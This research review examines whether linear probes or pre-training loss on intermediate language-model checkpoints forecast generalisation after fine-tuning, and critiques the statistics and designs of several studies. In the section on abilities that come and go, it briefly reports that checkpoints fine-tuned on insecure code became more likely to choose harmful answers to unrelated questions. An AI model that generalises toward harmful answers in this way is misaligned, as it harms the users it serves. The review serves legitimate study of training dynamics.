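The loss has an r of 0.61 in this case. With n = 50, t is 5.3 and the p-value is about 0.000003, but the published p-value is 0.00036, more than a hundred times larger. With n = 30, t is 4.05 and the p-value matches the published one. If the team measured the loss on only 30 checkpoints, the probe and the loss were predicting different sets of students, and no test of the difference between the two predictors would be valid without knowing which 30.

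It may just be a misprint. The probe still leads without this case, with an average R² of 0.63 (down from 0.64), compared with 0.35 (down from 0.36) for the loss.

### Did the students' activations change?

Yao and colleagues' paper leaves unclear whether they trained the whole model or only a linear head on a frozen backbone, and how impressive the probe's correlations are depends on which they did. The learning rate of 0.00001 is typical of full fine-tuning and low for a new linear head. The months of computation also suggest full fine-tuning, though not conclusively. With a frozen backbone, the team could have run each text through a checkpoint once, stored the activations and trained all five heads on them in minutes.

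If the backbone was frozen, the student and the probe are nearly the same measurement, since both are linear classifiers on the activations of the same checkpoint and differ mainly in their labels. A strong correlation between them would then be unsurprising. It would be useful evidence that a linear classifier can find an easily readable concept despite some wrong labels, but it would not show that a probe can predict what happens when fine-tuning changes the activations.

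The OLMo results don't rule out this reading. An R² of 0.44 or 0.56 is low for two versions of the same measurement, but noise limits how high R² can go. If a quarter of the variance in each accuracy were noise, R² could not exceed 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, even if the underlying quantities were identical.

If the team trained all the weights, the correlations are stronger evidence for the probe. They also fit better with the results of Mehri and Schütze, who updated every weight and still found a close link between probe accuracy and generalisation after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts.

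Yao and colleagues could resolve this by training both fully fine-tuned and frozen-backbone students on a dozen checkpoints. The difference in accuracy between the two would be the most informative result. A probe that predicted how much more accurate the fully fine-tuned student is would give developers information about fine-tuning itself.

### Accuracy, gain and the unnamed loss

The correlations use the student's accuracy rather than its gain over the supervisor, but they would be the same with either measure. Each series of students had a single supervisor, so the gain is the student's accuracy minus a constant. If the supervisor scores 62%, subtracting 62 points from every student's accuracy leaves r, R² and ρ unchanged.

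The strong ceiling, the accuracy the student could reach if trained on correct labels, is a more serious complication because it can change between checkpoints. Suppose the ceiling is 70% at one checkpoint and the student reaches 65%. At a later checkpoint the ceiling is 76% and the student reaches 71%. Training on weak labels lowers the student's accuracy by five points both times, so all of the improvement comes from the higher ceiling. A probe fitted to true labels should track the ceiling, so it could predict the student's accuracy without measuring how the supervisor's mistakes affect the student.

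The team would have to correlate probe accuracy with the gap between the ceiling and the student to test that. The distinction matters more for claims about weak supervision than for the broader question of how well a model generalises after fine-tuning, for which the student's accuracy is a good outcome measure.

The unnamed evaluation text is the easiest gap to fill, because the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints are public and measuring loss takes one pass through held-out text. Anyone could compute the loss of the same 100 checkpoints on several named collections, including the preference dialogues, and see how much R² changes. Doing this would also supply any missing values for Pythia on HH-RLHF.

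### Reanalysing the same checkpoints

Yao and colleagues have already fine-tuned and probed every checkpoint in both series, so they could run most of the following analyses without training another model.

Controlling for the training step would show whether the probe adds any information beyond how far training has progressed. If probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy each had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the step, the partial correlation between them would be 0.07 for OLMo on HH-RLHF, 0.30 for OLMo on CAI-Harmless, 0.48 for Pythia on HH-RLHF and 0.85 for Pythia on CAI-Harmless, where it would be only slightly lower than the correlation without the control.

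Adding the step as a control can still leave many false positives if the errors remain autocorrelated. In simulations with 100 points and an autocorrelation of 0.9, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary regression with time as a control gave a significant result for more than 40% of unrelated pairs. They got much closer to the correct 5% by also estimating the correlation between each error and the one before it, and adjusting the regression for it. With 50 points, this method gave false positives in about 7% of pairs. When the trend changed direction or slope, they had to include that change in the regression too, and this applies to accuracy that rises and then levels off.

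Removing the trend could also remove part of the effect we want to measure, because pre-training may improve the students by making the concept easier to read. A strong partial correlation would therefore be good evidence for the probe, but a weak one would not be decisive against it.

Another way to remove the trend is to test whether weak-to-strong accuracy rises more between two checkpoints when probe accuracy also rises more. Noise would weaken this correlation. If the real changes and the noise in the measured changes have the same variance, the correlation can't exceed 0.5 on average, even for a perfect predictor. Neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that the noise would probably be larger than the real changes, so it would be better to compare checkpoints several thousand steps apart.

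Generalisation could stay flat while the loss is above some threshold and improve as the loss falls below it, as Du and colleagues found for performance on exam questions. The team should therefore fit a curve to the loss, and an equally flexible one to probe accuracy. Because flexible curves can fit noise, the team should fit both on some stretches of training and score them on others. Leaving out single checkpoints would not be a fair test, since each one would closely resemble the neighbouring checkpoints used to fit the curve.

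One test is to compare the two predictors on only the late checkpoints, since the correlations leave out the last 104 Pythia checkpoints and 267 of the OLMo ones. If the early failures account for most of the probe's lead, the lead should shrink or disappear in this test. R² will probably be low for both predictors because the range of accuracies is narrower, but there are enough checkpoints to detect a modest relation: with 104 independent points, a correlation of 0.2 would be significant.

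The team could use the harmlessness probe to predict weak-to-strong accuracy on helpfulness, and the helpfulness probe to predict it on harmlessness. Yao and colleagues argue that what matters is how readable the particular concept is. If so, each probe should predict accuracy on its own task better than the other probe does. If the wrong probe does just as well, both are probably measuring general progress. The two concepts overlap somewhat, so a probe for something unrelated, such as a text's topic, would be a useful third comparison.

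### Training runs that differ only in their seed

All of these analyses still rely on only two training runs. The cleanest solution is to train the same model many times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The final models would all have had the same amount of training, so training progress couldn't explain why one generalises better than another.

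Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this with 278 small transformers. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are, without seeing the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on the new task of working out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each test example included cities from both groups.

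The final losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. The pre-training seed mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed, accounting for 74% of the variance in one experiment with 43 pre-trained models and ten fine-tuning seeds for each.

Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park fitted a linear probe for the answer to the new task. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the pre-training loss was clearly the better predictor of how the model would generalise.

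| | Loss | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of correlation with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Good models found in the best-ranked tenth, out of 15 | 2 | 7 |

The loss has the larger correlation, though with 278 models the difference could easily be due to chance. The probe was much better at finding the 15 models that generalise well (at least 30% accuracy), although it still missed more than half of them. A random tenth of the models would contain one or two of the 15, so choosing a tenth by loss was hardly better than choosing at random. The second row matters more to a developer who wants to pick the best run, but Yao and colleagues' correlations correspond to the first row.

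The probe's correlation doubled to 0.64 when Yang and Park added a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the model's activations. A probe uses the activations from before fine-tuning, so it should predict the result better when they change less. It therefore matters a lot whether Yao and colleagues froze the backbone.

Yang and Park also compared models with the same loss. In each of 266 runs, they took the checkpoint where held-out loss first reached about 0.96 and fine-tuned it. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. Something other than loss must account for that range. To test whether it was the activations, Yang and Park changed them directly.

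The researchers took two models that generalised badly and trained them to imitate the activations after the fifth of six layers in a model that generalised well, keeping this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose to 27% and 28%, but it stayed at about 7% when they trained the same models to imitate the good model's outputs instead. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates to the model as part of its activations raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect.

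This evidence is causal, unlike the Pythia and OLMo correlations. It supports the idea behind probing, that what a model can learn depends on how it already represents the relevant concepts. It gives less support to probe accuracy as a measurement, because copying activations changes far more than how readable one concept is. Yang and Park also found no single property of the activations that reliably predicted how well a model would fine-tune.

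Part of the result carries over to language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M on invented facts about who lives in which city and which country each city is in, then asked the models which country a person lives in. For people the models had never been asked this about, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% in the 160M models and from 30% to 54% in the 410M models. Making the worst 160M model imitate a better one's activations near the top of the network raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% when it was held close to its own original activations. Imitating an early layer added nothing, which suggests that an early-layer probe would be a poor choice for this task.

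One of the two 410M models whose activations helped other models scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its activations were evidently a good basis for the task, but fine-tuning didn't make good use of them. A probe fitted before fine-tuning could easily have overrated this model.

Yang and Park do not report how well loss or probe accuracy ranked the ten Pythia seeds. The models from van der Wal and colleagues would allow a proper test. They include ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The published results can't settle the question, because van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy without fine-tuning and probed for linguistic categories. But anyone could take all 50 runs at the same step, measure loss and probe accuracy for harmlessness, and fine-tune each model on the same weak labels.

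Ten seeds at one size are too few, since a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to be significant. Pooling the five sizes, after subtracting each size's average, lowers that threshold to about 0.29. The researchers should also report results without two of the 410M runs, which had sudden jumps in loss and ended up unusually inaccurate. Two such outliers could produce a high correlation for any measurement that detects a failed run. Similarly, when Van der Wal and colleagues used weight statistics to predict final accuracy, R² was 0.99 at 410M parameters, where the outliers were, and 0.03 at 160M.

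The main limitation is that the models are small. The largest has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, and models of all five sizes did no better than guessing on several of the harder benchmarks. If they also fail to learn harmlessness from weak labels, there will be no differences between seeds for the probe or the loss to predict.

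## Whether an early reading forecasts a later checkpoint

Yao and colleagues compared each checkpoint's probe accuracy and loss with that same checkpoint's performance after fine-tuning. A developer partway through a training run wants to know what the finished model will be able to do, which is harder to predict. Developers can extrapolate the loss curve, but they have no established way to extrapolate probe accuracy. In the closest experiments, researchers reuse an early probe on later checkpoints, which is a different task from forecasting.

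### Predicting which questions a checkpoint can answer

Liu and colleagues wanted a faster way to follow a model's abilities during training. On their hardware, running six benchmarks on one checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B took about 47 minutes, because the model had to write out its answers. Their best probe took about three minutes, because it needed only the activations for the questions.

This probe predicts whether the model will succeed, unlike a harmlessness probe, which predicts a property of the text. To make the labels, the team had the checkpoint answer each training question eight times. The label v is the share of correct answers, so six correct answers give a v of 0.75. The team then trained the probe to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and v.

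The team compared four predictors on the checkpoint at step 800,000. The first fits a straight line to the model's loss on each prompt. The linear probe fits a regression at every layer and averages the predictions. The LoRA probe adds small trainable matrices to the model's frozen weights. The fourth, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that runs alongside the large one. At layer k it computes

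Zₖ = Decoderₖ(Zₖ₋₁ + WₖHₖ)

where Hₖ stands for the large model's activations at that layer, Zₖ for the small transformer's own activations, and Wₖ for a learned matrix that converts the first to the width of the second.

The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. For AUROC, a question counts as a success if the checkpoint gets it right at least half the time.

| Predictor | AUROC | Mean squared error |
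|---|---|---|
| Loss on the prompt | 0.580 | 0.150 |
| Linear probe | 0.581 | 0.141 |
| LoRA probe | 0.676 | 0.134 |
| Submodel probe | 0.789 | 0.105 |

The tie between the linear probe and the loss is only indirect evidence about the two readings that Yao and colleagues compared. Unlike pre-training loss, the loss in this experiment varies from question to question within one checkpoint, and a question with very predictable wording can still be hard to answer.

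The linear probe was also a weak version of the method. It averaged the predictions from every layer, which gave the least informative layers as much influence as the best ones. A single regression on a well-chosen middle layer would have been a fairer test of linear probes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is highly non-linear. That may be right, but the submodel probe also has the advantages of combining the layers in order and being able to use every token in the question. When the team limited it to the first 16 of the 32 layers, its AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.773. With the first eight, it was 0.701.

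### Reusing an early probe

Liu and colleagues then froze their probes and applied them to later checkpoints. In the table, the early probes were trained about 15% of the way through each model's main pre-training run. The last column gives the score of a probe trained at or near the end.

| Model and probe | Early probe, own checkpoint | Early probe, last checkpoint | Late probe, last checkpoint |
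|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, submodel | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRA | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Apertus 8B, submodel | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3 32B, submodel | not given | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The submodel probe barely deteriorated after the model had trained on several trillion more tokens, but the LoRA probe's performance fell most of the way to chance. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the LoRA probe learns corrections to particular weights, which become obsolete as those weights change.

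The frozen probe takes a later checkpoint's activations as its input, so it can't predict anything about that checkpoint until the model has been trained to that point, although the paper describes the submodel result as forecasting future checkpoints. A developer at step 200,000 couldn't use it to predict how the model will generalise at step 1,400,000. The probe does reduce the time spent on benchmarks. Preparing it took about 8.4 hours, mostly to collect the model's answers, so it starts to save time overall after about 12 checkpoints.

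A high AUROC on a later checkpoint may also be easier to get than it seems. Questions that are hard for an early checkpoint tend to be hard for later ones, so a probe that predicted difficulty from the wording of a question would rank questions fairly well at every checkpoint without detecting any change in the model. To check for this, the probe could be compared with a classifier trained only on the text of the questions, or with a ranking of the test questions by how often the early checkpoint answered them correctly, but the study reports neither.

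Another experiment makes this concern more serious. The team added random noise to all the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint and compared its actual score with the score the probe predicted.

| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| Small amount of noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| Twice as much noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

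With the larger amount of noise, the model lost about 20 points, while the probe predicted a loss of six. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, as one would expect if it relied largely on their difficulty. Liu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a warning of substantial damage, since it takes little compute. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody relies on it to estimate how bad the damage is.

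The Apertus results have a similar weakness. The early probe's AUROC held up, but its mean squared error rose from 0.080 on the checkpoint it was trained on to 0.138 on the last one. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from that checkpoint being harder to predict and the rest from the early probe being out of date. An old probe is therefore less reliable at predicting the model's overall score than at predicting which questions it gets right, and developers who follow a training run usually care more about the overall score.

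Liu and colleagues say that in practice developers could skip the separate test set and train the probe directly on the benchmark they want to monitor. This would save time and might improve accuracy. But a probe that had memorised which questions the early checkpoint could answer might be even slower to detect a change.

The team published no such results for a frozen linear probe or for the line fitted to the loss, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two would stay accurate longer. The results also have no error bars, and some of the test sets are small. The programming benchmark HumanEval contributed only 64 test questions, so a change of several hundredths in its AUROC could easily be noise.

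### Abilities that come and go

An early reading can forecast a later result only if the result changes gradually or in some regular way. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes abilities that do neither. In its tests, continuing a pattern in the prompt gives the wrong answer. One prompt contains three solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and a model that does the arithmetic answers 8.

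OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval is about 2,400 training steps, or less than 1% of the training up to that point. Similar swings occurred on other tests and in other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. In some tests, the examples in the prompt had deliberately swapped labels, so that a positive film review counted as negative. In others, the model had to judge claims that sound false but are true.

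Pre-training loss fell smoothly over the same period, and scores on ten ordinary datasets also changed smoothly. The swings remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

These tests exaggerate how unstable a model is. The model must choose between two closely matched answers, and every question in a test tempts it in the same way, so a small shift in its preference can change nearly all the answers at once. Judging which of two replies is more harmful doesn't involve this shared temptation. But the researchers also found swings after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned checkpoints on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, then asked the model to name the city. In another,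 they fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code and measured whether the models became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions. Both kinds of generalisation appeared and disappeared during pre-training.

A checkpoint that generalises well on one dataset may not on another. On the swapped-label test, results for two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and correlations between sentiment and topic datasets were below 0.1. Results for paraphrased versions of the same dataset agreed closely. A developer would therefore need a separate forecast for almost every task.

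The researchers propose that simple pattern-matching circuits, which the model learns early, compete with more general ones for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevail. To test this, they continued training one checkpoint on different selections of data. Results on the arithmetic test swung widely when they chose the data at random. When they chose data from stretches of training that had favoured either the pattern or the arithmetic, the model settled on that behaviour. If this explanation is right, no measurement of a checkpoint can reliably forecast the next swing, because the swing depends partly on text the model has not yet been trained on.

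### The best of many layers

The researchers also tested whether five measures of activations and gradients could track these swings. Several of the measures estimate how complex the model's solution is, on the theory that simpler solutions generalise better. For each measure, they calculated the correlation with generalisation across checkpoints at every layer and kept the highest. These highest correlations averaged between 0.45 and 0.54 over 14 datasets.

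The same procedure gave 0.4 on random numbers, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. With 36 checkpoints, the correlation at any one layer for a measure unrelated to generalisation will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If a model has 64 layers and their correlations are independent, the highest will typically be more than two standard deviations above zero, or about 0.4. In practice, neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers this figure, but successive checkpoints are also similar, which raises it.

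The measures reached correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 with generalisation on some datasets but had no relation to it on others. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have activations that were either simple or complex by these measures.

Any linear probe study that reports the best layer needs the same random baseline. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the last layer for their correlations.

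The five measures included neither concept probes nor pre-training loss. Loss would almost certainly fail to track the swings, because it changes smoothly while accuracy goes from 81% to zero and back. A concept probe might do better, but the swapped-label test gives reason to doubt it. With normal labels, the models classified sentiment and topic with a stable 80% to 100% accuracy throughout pre-training. The concepts were evidently available all along, so a sentiment probe would probably have stayed accurate while the models' ability to follow the swapped labels fluctuated.

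### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Smaller variations can also spoil a forecast. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied a short warm-up in which a model trains on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. They compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and training data, testing them every 1,000 steps.

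They then checked whether the final checkpoint led to the same conclusion about the warm-up as the average of the last six. For the average score on ten benchmarks, the conclusion about whether the warm-up had helped was always the same, and the two estimates differed by about half a point. For BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the conclusions differed in six of the 12 combinations. In one case, the warm-up appeared to add 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but lowered the average over the last six by 0.3 points.

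In a longer run of a 3-billion-parameter model, the warmed-up version led on BLiMP by 3.1 points after 42 billion tokens. It was 0.7 points behind after 84 billion and 15.5 points behind after 100 billion, a much larger drop than extrapolating from the earlier figures would have predicted.

The noise also depends on what the test measures. On BLiMP, the standard deviation of the warm-up's effect across checkpoints was 5.7 points for semantics but only 0.9 for syntax. An early reading might therefore predict later results well for one concept but poorly for another.

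Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints would make both the early reading and the later result more reliable. Yao and colleagues averaged five fine-tuning runs for each checkpoint, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but not the variation between checkpoints. But a developer eventually has to release one model, and an average over checkpoints doesn't show whether that model performs worse than its neighbours.

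### Checkpoints from unfinished runs

An intermediate checkpoint has been trained on less text than the finished model, and it has not yet been through the final reduction in learning rate, which lets the weights settle.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for a model with one billion parameters. They trained it once on 160 billion tokens and took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion. They also trained separate models for 20 and 40 billion tokens, with the learning rate fully reduced by the end of each run. They then fine-tuned all four on the same 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems. The mathematics scores in the table are the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

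| Model | General benchmarks before fine-tuning | Mathematics, level 1 | Mathematics, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The checkpoints were less than half a point behind before fine-tuning and 2.5 to 8.6 points behind afterwards. The benchmarks that developers usually watch during pre-training had shown almost no sign of this difference.

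The mathematics scores come from one run of each kind and are fairly noisy. The checkpoint at 40 billion tokens did worse than the one at 20 billion. But the complete run did better in every comparison, including those where each model had only one attempt.

Qi and colleagues warn against using intermediate checkpoints as substitutes for fully trained small models. Intermediate checkpoints also cause problems for forecasts within one run. If a developer fits a trend to fine-tuning results from the middle of the run, the final model may do better than the trend predicts simply because its learning rate has fallen. To avoid this, the developer could copy each checkpoint, train the copy briefly while lowering the learning rate, and fine-tune the copy instead. This needs more compute, and it may not always help, because a falling learning rate may be part of why overtrained models are harder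 to fine-tune.

Even fine-tuning results from complete runs, which measure the outcome of interest directly, can fail to predict which model will do better after more pre-training. Qi and colleagues also compared models with one and four billion parameters after the same additional training on mathematics and the same fine-tuning. When each had been pre-trained on 80 billion tokens of general text, the smaller model solved 12.1% of the mathematics problems at the first attempt and the larger one 11.3%. With 160 billion tokens, the smaller one solved 12.8% and the larger one 22.0%.

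### Information a model can't yet use

A probe may detect information long before the model can use it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found an extreme case in OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences and, while it processed one of them, added a vector to its activations that was four times as long as a typical activation. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

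| Checkpoint | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The first row is from step 1,000 of about 656,000. After that, the probe's accuracy rose by less than one point, while the model went from guessing to answering nearly nine questions in ten correctly. The probe's accuracy could not have forecast when the model would improve, because it was already close to its final value.

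The probe was already 37.2% accurate on the untrained network (step 0), compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The architecture alone carries some trace of the altered sentence to the end of the prompt, so high probe accuracy here also does not mean that pre-training had taught the model much.

The size of the gap depends on the experimental setup. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model answered only 37.7% of the questions correctly, while the probe was 83.1% accurate. They chose the main setting after looking at results from many others. The task is also artificial, since nobody adds large vectors to a model's activations in normal use.

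The comparison was also uneven. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, whereas the model had to answer without any. A fairer test of what a probe can predict about fine-tuning would train the early checkpoint on the same 288 examples. Rubin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning improved performance on this kind of task, so the early checkpoint might have done much better. Their result is strong evidence that a probe can't forecast when a model will be able to answer a prompt, but much weaker evidence about whether a probe can predict the results of fine-tuning.

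An older study, *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), supports this distinction. It fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints on 6,000 examples for each of several tasks, including MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With four-example prompts, the checkpoints' performance on MNLI stayed flat throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, so pre-training had been improving the model in a way that prompting did not reveal.

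A linear probe ought to detect this kind of hidden progress, but Sun and Dredze did not train any. They did notice that on the tasks the model could learn without fine-tuning, its prompted scores stopped improving at around step 342,000. On the other tasks, the benefits of more pre-training levelled off at around step 424,000. If the two points are usually close together, a developer could use the first to estimate the second. The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and Sun and Dredze present the match as an observation that needs checking.

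Fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints may reveal a coming ability earlier than probe accuracy or pre-training loss does. Sun and Dredze mention work by Snell and colleagues, also from 2024, that used the results of such fine-tuning to predict when an ability would emerge. This forecasts later checkpoints from earlier ones, but it requires the fine-tuning runs that a probe or loss measurement was supposed to replace.

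### A direct test

Existing data and public checkpoints would be enough for a first test of whether probe accuracy forecasts later generalisation. Mehri and Schütze already have 70 kinds of fact, each with a linear probe and a fine-tuning task that gives the answers new names. They could fit the probes on an early OLMo 3 checkpoint, fine-tune the last checkpoint on the new names, and check whether the kinds of fact with the highest early probe accuracy also generalise best.

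Facts that are easy early on will often be easy later, so the researchers should also fine-tune the early checkpoint and check whether the probe forecasts the last checkpoint better than those results do. If the probe adds nothing to the fine-tuning results, it could still save compute, but it would not be detecting anything that fine-tuning misses. The most useful test cases would be facts on which the early checkpoint generalises badly and the last one generalises well, since a developer would want to know about those abilities in advance.

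This test would leave out pre-training loss, which is the same for all 70 kinds of fact. To include it, researchers would need many training runs. They would record each run's loss and probe accuracy at the same early step, then compare how well the two predict the fine-tuning results at the end.
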